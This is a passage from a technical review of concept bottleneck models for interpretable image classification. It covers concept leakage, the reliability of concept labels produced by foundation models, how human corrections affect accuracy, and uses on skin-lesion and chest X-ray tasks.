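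Concepts can also help when the test images differ from the training images. In 12 tests of this kind, such as recognising dogs next to shelves after training on dogs in boats, the concept model beat a linear model on CLIP's features every time, typically by more than ten percentage points. A concept set without "indoor" or "outdoor" makes it harder for the classifier to rely on the setting. In a related test with indoor and outdoor pets, the researchers still checked by hand that the list contained no such concepts.

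Wrong scores do a different kind of damage. If a concept score contains random noise, least squares shrinks its weight by the factor

(variance of the true concept) / (variance of the true concept + variance of the noise)

When the two variances are equal, the weight is halved. The weights of correlated concepts shift to compensate, even if their own scores are perfect. A noisy score for "striped chest" could therefore inflate the weight of "brown back", making both the explanation and the prediction less accurate. Machine-made concept labels are one likely source of this noise.

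### What the bird concepts can support

Nobody knows the true ε for a real task, but the human labels in CUB allow an estimate. Saralajew and colleagues used these labels to examine where the accuracy of CBMs comes from, though they studied models trained on human annotations, not label-free ones.

They started with the class-level labels, which Koh and colleagues had made by majority vote within each species. These labels match the crowdworkers' answers for individual images on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers workers were certain about raises agreement to about 84% and discards nearly half of the pairs. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent, which can happen when only one sex of a species has it. In the rest, the species normally has the concept but the worker didn't see it in that photograph.

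A model that identifies what each photograph shows should therefore match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, but standard CBMs match them about 95% of the time. Some of the difference may come from workers' mistakes, since a model can be right where a worker was wrong. But much of it probably arises because the models recognise the species and then predict its typical concepts, whether or not they are visible. Koh and colleagues measured their low concept error, about 3%, against these class-level labels, so it is weak evidence that the model detects the concepts in the photograph.

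Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the per-image labels instead of the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. When the researchers masked the concepts that workers had marked as not visible, the neural network again scored 37.5%, boosted decision trees 36.0% and a linear classifier 32.5%. On these labels, a linear final layer therefore lowers accuracy by about five points, much less than the gap of more than 32 points between the neural network and the widely used concept models.

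A concept-based model could score above 37% without leakage. Some of the crowdworkers' labels are wrong. The labels are also yes-or-no answers, while a model can measure how yellow a belly is or how long a beak looks. And with about 24 training photographs per species, a classifier may not find the best rule that the labels allow. Saralajew and colleagues call the figure the centre of a "reference band". A score well above it still needs an explanation, and leakage is one possibility.

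### Where the extra accuracy comes from

To look for that explanation, the researchers varied how much of the image each feature can depend on. A ResNet-50 feature can depend on most or all of the photograph. BagNet is a similar network, but each of its features depends on one small square patch, and a concept's score comes from the patch that matches it best. The researchers trained the concept scores on class-level labels, froze them, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores alone.

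| Backbone | Patch size, in a 224 × 224 image | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

Restricting the view to 33 × 33 patches lowers accuracy by 29 points, to near the reference band. Most of the class information in the ResNet's scores therefore depends on context beyond a small patch. Some of that context is legitimate, because nobody can judge the shape or size of a bird from a patch a seventh as wide as the picture. The researchers acknowledge that BagNet may also differ from ResNet in ways other than patch size.

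Training the concept scores on the class labels as well brought back some of the lost accuracy. With BagNet-33, joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

A model that uses small patches can still rely on the wrong part of an image. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether each concept's strongest patch lay near the body part it names. With class-level labels, it did for 80% of head concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. Every photograph of a species has the same class-level labels, so a model can predict a tail concept from the head, which identifies the species well. With per-image labels, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%.

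They also blurred the relevant body part and measured how the concept's score changed. One of the models was a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. Blurring the part lowered the CEM's concept scores by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user couldn't tell from the scores why the prediction had changed.

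Tying concepts to the right image regions doesn't have to lower accuracy much. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a CBM on CLIP using outlines of the image regions that show each concept. Its concepts matched their regions better than those of 12 other models on all six datasets with such outlines, and its accuracy was competitive with that of CBMs trained on human concept labels. With outlines and concept labels for only 5% of the training images, its accuracy was within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's. Unlike in BagNet, information from the whole image can reach each location in this model, so its accuracy may also depend partly on context.

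### What carries over to label-free models

The 37% and 82% figures were measured with CUB's human labels. A language model's list contains different concepts, which might allow higher or lower accuracy. Most label-free methods also don't use joint training, so it can't distort their scores.

Label-free CBMs do share the problem of context, because they usually compute their concept scores from features of the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeon and colleagues in which these scores kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted. VLG-CBM shares the problem of class-level labels, because its concept labels depend partly on the class.

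CUB may also be an unusually hard case. Galliamov and colleagues tested their leakage penalty on human-labelled CBMs for three datasets. The table shows their results for one standard type of CBM, with jointly trained, graded scores. The last column gives the better result from two versions of the penalty.

| Dataset | Opaque network | CBM | CBM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 91.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
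| AwA2 (animals) | 89.3% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| aPY (everyday objects and animals) | 86.6% | 79.7% | 86.0% |

On aPY, a change in training closed nearly all of a seven-point accuracy gap without adding any concepts, so missing concepts can't have caused most of it. On CUB, the same change left a 19-point gap, which fits the audit's finding that the bird concepts contain too little information. A developer who sees only the initial gap can't tell these cases apart.

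### Adding concepts

If the concept set is the problem, the obvious fix is to add concepts. This keeps the bottleneck intact, and each decision is still a sum of contributions from named concepts. A new concept helps only if it separates classes that the model confuses and if the model can score it correctly.

A longer concept list can hurt accuracy when training data are scarce. Each concept name stays readable, but if the list is long enough to match a linear probe's accuracy, the full explanation of a decision may have hundreds of terms.

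### Letting some information around the concepts

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar expect that some tasks have no adequate set of human concepts, because people lack expertise about some of the relevant features. For these tasks, they suggest fitting an opaque model to the CBM's errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid post-hoc CBM, which almost matched a linear probe on CIFAR-100, fits its residual this way. The concept part stays as readable as before, because the method fits it first and then freezes it. But the residual can outweigh the concepts in the final prediction, and correcting a concept doesn't change the residual.

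Other models train the concepts and the side channel together, which gives the concepts less protection. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much such models depend on the unnamed part. They run each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel fixed at a value that doesn't depend on the image. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree:

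SIS = (1/N) Σ 1[normal prediction = prediction with the side channel fixed]

If fixing the side channel changes 300 predictions out of 1,000, the SIS is 70%. Completeness would not capture all of this dependence. If the side channel merely repeats what the concepts already contain, the concepts are complete, but a final layer that relies on the copy still gives an unreadable explanation.

Debot and Marra tested several designs on two datasets with human concept labels. On CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models predicted attributes such as "young" from others such as "grey hair". On the other dataset, the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as a concept. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values, even on the digit task, where the concepts determine the sum, and even when their final part was flexible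 enough to add the digits.

They then added a penalty to the training loss for disagreement between the two predictions. The penalty's strength sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence from the side channel. For the attribute "young", they compared the most accurate linear models trained with and without the penalty. The model trained without it scored 84.94%, and many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed units. With the penalty, the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy was only 0.2 points lower, at 84.75%. This improvement comes from a single yes-or-no task, though, and large weights on concepts don't guarantee that the side channel never determines the prediction.

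On the digit task, models with a linear final layer were either accurate but entirely dependent on the side channel, or readable but very inaccurate. The side channel compensated for the simple final layer rather than for missing concepts. Similarly, a linear layer on crest and eye-ring could solve the XOR task if the side channel supplied units for "crest without eye-ring" and "eye-ring without crest".

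This result depends partly on the design of the output. Debot and Marra's models make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible sum. An ordinary CBM instead picks the class with the highest total, which allows a linear layer to add digits perfectly. If the digits are a and b, and each candidate sum s gets the total 2s(a + b) − s², the correct sum has the highest total. A linear final layer therefore limits a model that chooses among many classes less than the experiment suggests.

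Debot and Marra also tried a design that resembles Res-CBM, a method by Shang and colleagues. It combines a concept part with a residual part, and trains the concept part to predict the class by itself so that the model relies on it as much as possible. This raised the SIS only slightly, so encouraging a model to use its concepts evidently does little to discourage it from using the residual. Distilling a linear probe into the final layer avoids this problem because it adds no unnamed units, but it has closed only part of the accuracy gap.

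### Promising no loss at all

Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss*, convert an existing classifier into a CBM without changing its predictions. Their method, CBM-zero, uses an invertible mapping from the network's features to concept scores. If M is the mapping, f(x) the features and W the original final weights, then in the simplest, linear case

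W f(x) = (W M⁻¹) (M f(x))

The concept scores are M f(x), and their weights are W M⁻¹. One can recover the features from the scores, so the accuracy is exactly the original network's. The prediction becomes a sum of concept contributions, and a user can correct it by changing a score.

The equation holds for every invertible M, including one with random entries, so the unchanged accuracy is no evidence that the scores match their names. An invertible mapping also needs at least as many scores as independent features, or 512 for a small CLIP model and 2,048 for a ResNet-50. Users can read the names and the sum, but the sum is long, and they have to test separately whether the names are right. Wang and colleagues report that the explanations are comparable to those of other CBMs.

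## Do foundation models recognise the concepts they are asked to label?

Checking whether a concept score matches its name requires a comparison with human labels. Most papers on label-free CBMs skip that comparison and report class accuracy. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared human labels with concept labels from three foundation models: CLIP, Grounding DINO (the detector behind VLG-CBM) and LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that answered a yes-or-no question about each concept in each image.

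### Three labellers, three datasets

The researchers needed datasets that already had human concept labels, and chose three:

- Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of one object in a coloured room. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to spot a red pill.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict the gender label from 39 other attributes, such as eyeglasses or a goatee.
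- CUB contains the bird photographs, with the usual 112 concepts and 200 species.

Every method used the same concept list, lightly edited from the datasets' own attributes ("has_wing_color::white" became "white wing"). No language model had to write the list, which removes one source of error and leaves only the labelling to test.

Precision is the share of a labeller's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the concepts present that it labels as such. Suppose 20 of 100 birds have a striped wing, and a labeller labels 25 birds as having one, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. The table gives averages over all concepts.

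| Labeller | Shapes3d, precision | Shapes3d, recall | CelebA, precision | CelebA, recall | CUB, precision | CUB, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% | 30% | 58% | 65% | 53% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% | 64% | 56% | 54% | 97% | 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% | 13% | 69% | 67% | 92% | 66% |

The labels were worst on Shapes3d, which has the simplest images. Each image has exactly five of the 42 concepts, so random labels would have a precision of about 12%, and LLaVA-Phi3 did hardly better. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial scenes differ too much from the photographs these models were trained on. Some of the concept names may also be a problem, since nobody could identify a "slightly big object" without seeing the other sizes.

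CLIP's figures also slightly overstate its performance. CLIP outputs a similarity score rather than a yes or no, so the researchers used some of the human labels to fit a cut-off for each concept. A label-free method wouldn't have those labels.

Grounding DINO's result on birds is the one clear success, but it is uncertain. Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of only 72% for the same detector on CUB. The difference may come from VLG-CBM's class-by-class search. If the human labels for each species determine which concepts to search for, a concept that the species lacks never gets a box, and precision will be high even if the detector recognises concepts poorly. The script that prompted LLaVA-Phi3 also takes the image's class name, which could let the model match CUB's species-level labels without recognising the concepts in the image.

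All three labellers are modest by 2026 standards. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because of their cost, but expected that these models might do better. GPT-4.1, which labels images for the Mechanistic CBM, matched at most 74% of CUB's noisy human labels.

### Good classes from bad concepts

The researchers then trained CBMs on the machine-made labels and evaluated both the class predictions and the concept scores. They evaluated the concept scores with AUROC, a ranking measure on which random guessing gives 0.5.

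However, many of the published values are far below 0.5. The label-free CBM has 0.31 on Shapes3d, which as an AUROC would mean that it usually ranks images without a concept above images with it. *Concepts Worth Having*, a later paper by Debole and colleagues, gives an AUROC of 0.72 for what appears to be the same model, since its class score is identical. The lower numbers appear to be areas under the precision-recall curve, although the article doesn't call them that. On that measure, guessing scores only the share of images that have the concept (about 12% to 22% here). The table uses the later figures because their scale is clear. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged here over the classes.

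| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d, class F1 | Shapes3d, concept AUROC | CelebA, class F1 | CelebA, concept AUROC | CUB, class F1 | CUB, concept AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

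The label-free CBM finds red pills almost perfectly, but its concept scores are often wrong. On birds, it classifies nearly as well as the CBM with human labels, although its concept scores are slightly worse than guessing.

The comparison with LaBo suggests where that accuracy comes from. Both models depend on CLIP's labels, and LaBo's bird concepts are better, yet its class score is less than half as high. The main difference is that the label-free CBM had a backbone trained on birds. On CelebA, class accuracy and concept accuracy even point in opposite directions, because the CBM with human labels has by far the best concepts and the lowest class score. (VLG-CBM's 0.49 on Shapes3d is about what a model would score by always answering "no", if one picture in 40 shows a red pill.)

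The test is harsher than normal use in one respect, because Debole and colleagues switched off the filters that Oikarinen and colleagues use to drop concepts that CLIP or the backbone handles badly. Those filters might have removed some of the worst units.

One of CLIP's mistakes is easy to picture. In both models that use CLIP, the score for "green object" also reflects green floors, green walls, and everything lime. CLIP seems to register that the picture contains green without tying the colour to the object. To measure such mixing, the researchers trained random forests to predict the human labels from the concept scores and recorded how much each prediction relied on each score. If P_ij is the share of score i's importance that goes to predicting concept j, and there are k concepts, the disentanglement of score i is

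D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij

This measure equals 1 if the score is informative about only one concept, and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. A "green object" score that was equally informative about those six green and lime concepts, out of 42, and uninformative about the rest would get 0.52. On Shapes3d, the label-free CBM averages 0.28, equivalent to an even spread over about 15 concepts, compared with 0.99 for the CBM with human labels. A low value can also mean that a score carries little information about any concept, which was probably true of some units in these models.

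### Learning wrong labels well

A developer without human labels can still check how well a model predicts its own machine-made labels on new images. On this test, De Santis and colleagues' Mechanistic CBM has a mean AUROC of 90% on CUB, compared with 62% for their modified VLG-CBM. The modified VLG-CBM's score is plainly bad, but Mechanistic CBM's is harder to interpret.

Suppose a labeller is right about 80% of images and the model agrees with the labeller on 90%. The model is right about 90% of images if all the disagreements fall where the labeller was wrong, and 70% if they all fall where the labeller was right. We cannot distinguish these cases from the machine labels alone. A model that copied its labeller perfectly would be right about 80% of images.

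On Shapes3d, LaBo and the label-free CBM both had a concept AUROC of 0.72 and a disentanglement of 0.28. LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly, while the label-free CBM learns to imitate them. The imitation was close to perfect, so better training of the concept layer could hardly have helped.

### Deleting the evidence

A concept score can also be correct even though the model used the wrong features, as when it infers a tail concept from a bird's head. This inference fails when the bird has an unusual tail. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* calls a concept predictor's reliance on the relevant features "locality", proposes three metrics for it, and argues that interpreting a concept is vacuous if its prediction rests on spurious features. That seems too strong for typical birds, where the inference is usually correct, but it holds for unusual birds, which a user most needs to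 check.

An obvious way to test whether a model recognises a concept is to delete the image region that shows it and measure how much the score drops. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that label-free CBMs often fail to locate concepts in the relevant regions. Saralajew and colleagues attribute to that paper the finding that 87–90% of a score remains after the deletion, which seems to be strong evidence that the models don't recognise the concepts.

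How serious this result is depends on where the scale of the scores begins. In the earlier invented example, CLIP gave 0.30 to a deer with antlers and 0.22 to a deer without them. Removing the antlers would therefore leave 73% of the score, even though CLIP had reacted correctly. If the experiment used raw CLIP similarities, which tend to lie in a narrow range, the percentage overstates the problem.

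A fairer test also deletes a region of about the same size elsewhere in the image. If deleting the feet lowers the score for "striped wing" as much as deleting the wing does, the score isn't measuring the wing.

### When a true correction gives a worse answer

Concept errors would matter less if people could simply fix them. To find out what corrections achieve, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built datasets in which they know every concept's correct label. One contains pictures of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts that each come in two versions, such as a round or a square head, and a known rule determines the robot's type from its parts. An opaque network classified 88% of the robots correctly.

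The table shows the accuracy of CBMs with different concept sets when a user corrects the uncertain concepts without error. The last three rows show label-free CBMs.

| Concepts and labels | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule, true labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Concepts a human annotator would list, true labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
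| The annotator's concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

Correcting one concept per robot raises accuracy by six or seven points with true labels, but lowers it by eleven with CLIP's labels for the same concepts. With CLIP's labels, correcting every concept leaves the model little better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets.

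To find the cause, they "corrected" the models with the models' own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the classifier had been using information in the exact values of the scores (leakage), which any correction removes. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, that the final layer learned its weights from graded scores and works poorly with zeros and ones, but under either explanation users lose accuracy when they correct concepts.

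They also had a language model make the corrections by looking at the image. It answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, as did a simulated human expert. But in the CBM with true labels, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on one concept, whether the robot has knees, where it did no better than chance. The concept detectors also failed on knees, so that concept needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the gains swapped too. An average accuracy of 80% is therefore a poor guide to how useful a labeller is, unless one knows which concepts it gets wrong.

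This result also shows a drawback of filtering out concepts that a model can't detect, since these may be the concepts where a person's corrections would help. When Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight for knees to zero, much as a filter would, the CBM became more accurate before corrections. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the original model.

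Small errors also add up when a decision needs many concepts. In another of their tests, a model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each concept is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)^27

An error rate of 1% per concept would leave 24% of boards with at least one wrong concept, and an error rate of 3% would leave 56%. The measured effect was similar. Blurrier images made each detector only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The share of boards that an ordinary CBM could decide without help, at a target accuracy of 99%, fell from 80% to 59%. These detectors learned from true labels, so if anything the calculation underestimates the problem for label-free models.

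### What people correct

Real users can tell wrong concepts from right ones, but they leave most of the wrong ones uncorrected. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In the email study, where the concepts were vaguer, they changed 22% and 9%.

This helps more when errors are more common. The sparrow figures imply 3.3 useful and 4.5 harmful edits per 100 concepts if one concept in ten is wrong, and about 13 useful and 3 harmful edits if four in ten are wrong.

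In the sparrow study, participants were right 88% of the time when they had edited a concept and 79% when they hadn't. In the email study, editing made no difference. Participants who used the editing function were also less confident that the model could beat a novice than people who saw only its answer, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes.

Bogani and colleagues trained their concepts on human labels and chose bird photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, so their study is close to a best case. Users would encounter more errors with automated concepts, and the robot experiment suggests that even users' valid edits could hurt.

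### A few hundred labelled images

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues ask how many human labels it takes to repair the concepts. Their method, VH-CBM, ignores CLIP's text encoder and uses only its image features. For each concept, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from nearby examples, spreads the few human labels to all other images. Its measure of nearness is

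K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

where a and b are the feature vectors of two images, and α and ρ are constants that the method learns. With α at 1 and ρ at 1.41, their approximate starting values, a labelled image at distance 1 counts with a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 4 with a weight of 0.02. An image far from every labelled example gets an uncertain score, which is itself useful to know. A linear layer on the concept scores then learns the classes from the whole training set.

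The table gives the concept F1. The human labels come from the datasets, so no new experts took part.

| Method | Images with human concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | None | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | None | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Original CBM | 340 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM on CLIP | 340 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM on DINOv3 | 340 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
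| Original CBM | All | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

In the Shapes3d column, matching CLIP's image features with phrases gave a concept AUROC of 0.72, while reading the same kind of features with the help of 340 labelled images gave 0.95. CLIP's image encoder evidently does distinguish a green object from a green wall, and much of the failure comes from using phrases to identify the concepts. The features of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels or text, can't be matched with phrases, but a few labelled examples work just as well for it.

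The scores are also better calibrated, meaning a concept scored 0.8 is present about 80% of the time. On these three datasets the calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.21 or more for the models that rely on machine labels. A user could therefore look first at the least certain concepts, those with scores near 0.5.

Labelling 340 bird photographs for 112 concepts still requires 38,080 yes-or-no judgements, about 7% of the full set. Debole and colleagues tried to make the labelling more useful by asking about the image-concept pairs with the most uncertain scores. For CelebA, each round draws 95 images with 3,705 image-concept pairs and asks about 2,340 of those pairs, as many as 60 fully labelled images would need. This made little difference by the end, when labelling random images gave a concept F1 within about 0.02 of the uncertainty-based selection on all three datasets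 and was sometimes slightly better.

### Training a concept to look in the right place

Presence labels record whether a concept appears in an image, but not where. The evidence-aligned CBM in Yan and colleagues' *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* learns the location from outlines of the relevant regions. For each concept, the model computes a map with one value per image location and averages the map to get the concept score. Three penalties shape the maps. One encourages the features inside an outlined beak to match the filter for that beak concept better than the filters for other concepts. The other two encourage positive map values inside the outline and negative values outside it.

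The remaining penalty builds the fairer deletion test into the training. The method blurs and scrambles the outlined region in one copy of the image and a region of similar size in another. Let Δ_target and Δ_control be the resulting changes in the concept score. The main part of the penalty is

log(1 + exp(0.25 − (Δ_control − Δ_target)))

If hiding the beak lowers the "curved beak" score by 2.0 and hiding part of the wing lowers it by 0.3, the penalty is 0.21. If hiding either one lowers it by 2.0, the penalty is 0.83, because the score is not specific to the beak. Two smaller terms reward a drop when the beak is hidden and penalise any change when something else is hidden.

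The model beat its best competitor by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, at matching each concept's strongest evidence to the annotated region. It still led by 3.4 to 29.3 points when it had outlines and concept labels for only 5% of the training images and its competitors had their usual supervision.

This method is not label-free, and drawing outlines takes more work than giving yes-or-no answers. A detector such as Grounding DINO could draw boxes instead, but the boxes would have to be accurate, and more than 80% of its concept labels on Shapes3d were wrong.

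## What changes in medicine and other specialised domains?

A label-free CBM for a medical task needs a language model that can list the signs relevant to the diagnosis and a vision-language model that can detect those signs in the image. If the language model lists eight of the ten signs a dermatologist would use, and the vision-language model detects half of those eight, the classifier has only four signs to work with. General-purpose versions of both models learned mostly from everyday text and images, so both are likely to be weak in a specialised domain.

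### Two failures on skin lesions

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows both weaknesses on ISIC2018, a set of about 10,000 magnified training photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. For this dataset, a language model proposed the concepts "warm to the touch" and "medical report". A doctor can feel a patient's skin, so the language model evidently had some medical knowledge, but it proposed concepts that a photograph can't show.

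Concepts can also be harder to detect in medical images. De Santis and colleagues measured how well their Mechanistic CBM predicts its own machine-made concept labels on new images. The mean AUROC was 81% on skin lesions, compared with 90% on birds and 89% on ImageNet. The modified VLG-CBM averaged 73% on skin lesions, and the worst tenth of its concepts averaged 53%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers suspect that its detector, Grounding DINO, labels medical images less accurately than GPT-4.1 does, but they couldn't check without expert labels.

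In one case, the Mechanistic CBM misclassified a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, mainly because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". The lesion had no such nests, and setting the score to zero produced the correct diagnosis. The model had a suitable vocabulary of concepts but misjudged whether this one was present. Few people other than dermatologists could make that correction.

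The same model also gave small weights to terms about skin tone when identifying ordinary moles. De Santis and colleagues think GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting used to show it where each concept was. Anyone reviewing the model for clinical use would want to find and remove such terms, which is possible when they are named.

### The accuracy gap on skin lesions

The table gives balanced accuracy on ISIC2018 because some lesions are much more common than others. NCC 5 again means about five concepts per decision, and the average is taken over the same limits as before.

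| Method | NCC 5 | Average | Gap to the opaque network at NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque ResNet-50 | 75.37% | n/a | n/a |
| Mechanistic CBM | 70.14% | 71.54% | 5.2 |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 64.63% | 70.80% | 10.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 64.29% | 67.30% | 11.1 |
| *Discover-then-Name*, CLIP transformer | 42.47% | 53.56% | 32.9 |

The Mechanistic CBM's gap is a little wider than on birds (3.0 points) and ImageNet (4.0). The label-free CBM's gap is narrower than its gaps on birds and ImageNet, probably because there are only seven classes to separate. So the gap isn't always larger on a medical dataset, but this depends on the measure. In ordinary accuracy, which mostly reflects performance on common lesions, the label-free CBM is 17.9 points behind the opaque network.

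Concepts taken from the network help most when explanations have to be short. The Mechanistic CBM leads the modified VLG-CBM by 5.5 points at NCC 5, but by less than one point on average across all the NCC limits.

*AnyBottle* scored only 2.2 points below its opaque teacher on the same seven classes, but Stammer and colleagues describe that teacher as weak, and its backbone wasn't trained on skin lesions, unlike that of De Santis and colleagues' opaque network. AnyBottle also needed 447 concepts, far more than on any other image dataset. The first 135 were enough for 90% of its final accuracy, and reaching 98% took more than twice as many. A dermatologist could check all 447 names once, but could hardly read them for every patient.

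*Discover-then-Name* came even closer to an opaque model on its own backbone in those experiments, using roughly ten times as many concepts as AnyBottle. Yet it has by far the largest gap in the table above. The difference comes partly from the comparator and partly from the limit on the number of concepts. CLIP's general concepts can apparently support a diagnosis when many are used together, but no five of them describe a lesion well.

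### A chest X-ray pipeline, step by step

One remedy is to replace CLIP with a model trained on the relevant kind of image. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) did this in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* for pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Their X-rays were labelled only for whether pneumothorax was present, with no concept labels. They adapted the procedure of Oikarinen and colleagues and used CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on chest X-ray datasets.

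| Step | Original label-free CBM | Chest X-ray version |
|---|---|---|
| Propose concepts | GPT-3 | GPT-4o |
| Drop long phrases | Over 30 characters | Over 50 characters |
| Drop restated class names and duplicates | CLIP's text encoder and a sentence encoder | CXR-CLIP, similarity above 0.9 |
| Drop concepts missing from the images | Mean of the five highest CLIP scores too low | Highest CXR-CLIP similarity below 0.2 |
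| Label the images | CLIP's graded scores | CXR-CLIP's scores, converted to yes or no |

The prompt describes GPT-4o as an expert in the field. It includes much the same requests as the original prompts, plus a request for signs associated with the absence of the condition. CXR-CLIP then takes over all of CLIP's roles in the original method. GPT-4o still writes the list, so the list depends on a general language model's knowledge of radiology.

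The last step uses 2-means clustering, which splits a list of numbers into two groups so that each number is closer to its own group's average than to the other's. Suppose five X-rays have similarities of 0.21, 0.23, 0.25, 0.39 and 0.42 to some phrase. The group averages are 0.23 and 0.405, so the cut-off falls at about 0.32 and the last two images count as showing the concept. The method needs no labelled examples, but it always produces two groups, even if no image shows the concept. When the scores form a single symmetrical hump, it labels about half the images "present".

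An opaque network reached 80.0% accuracy on this task, and an ordinary CBM trained on the generated concepts reached 76.6%. Giving the CBM a small neural network as its final layer raised its accuracy only to 76.7%, so the loss must come from something missing in the concept list or the concept scores, not from the simplicity of the final layer. A variant that models how concepts occur together reached 78.4%, within the margin of error of the opaque network's accuracy.

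De Felice and colleagues' own model, C²BM, scored 80.5%. It arranges the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, and computes each variable from its direct causes:

V_i = Σ_j θ_j(x) V_j

Here V_j are the causes of variable V_i. A neural network computes the weights θ_j(x) for each image x from unnamed features of that image. If a cause has a score of 0.5, the network can produce a total of +2 with a weight of 4, or −2 with a weight of −4. The weight can therefore determine the whole diagnosis, whatever the concept's score is. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function of the image regardless of the graph. This helps accuracy, but it also means that matching an opaque network's accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are sufficient.

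A test on simulated lung-disease data supports this reading. Removing some of the concepts lowered the ordinary CBM from 71.2% to 56.0%, but C²BM only from 71.4% to 70.8%, because its unnamed features almost completely made up for the missing concepts.

### Building models for one specialty

By 2024, dermatology had a counterpart to CXR-CLIP. *Transparent Medical Image AI via an Image–Text Foundation Model Grounded in Medical Literature* describes MONET, which Kim, Gadgil and colleagues trained on 105,550 skin images paired with text from the medical literature. Dermatologists verified MONET's concept annotations, which were competitive with those of models trained on human concept labels. The medical literature describes diseases in professional language, so a phrase such as "blue-white veil" is far more likely to appear next to a matching picture there than on the general web.

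Specialised training data doesn't guarantee a better model. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared image encoders on breast cancer detection. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, had an AUROC of 89.0% on ultrasound and 77.9% on mammograms. A large general CLIP model scored 93.5% and 82.4%, and even a smaller general one did slightly better than BiomedCLIP. The general model was weaker on signs specific to one kind of scan, such as how strongly tissue reflects ultrasound, or calcifications on mammograms. Developers therefore have to test an encoder on the concepts their task needs.

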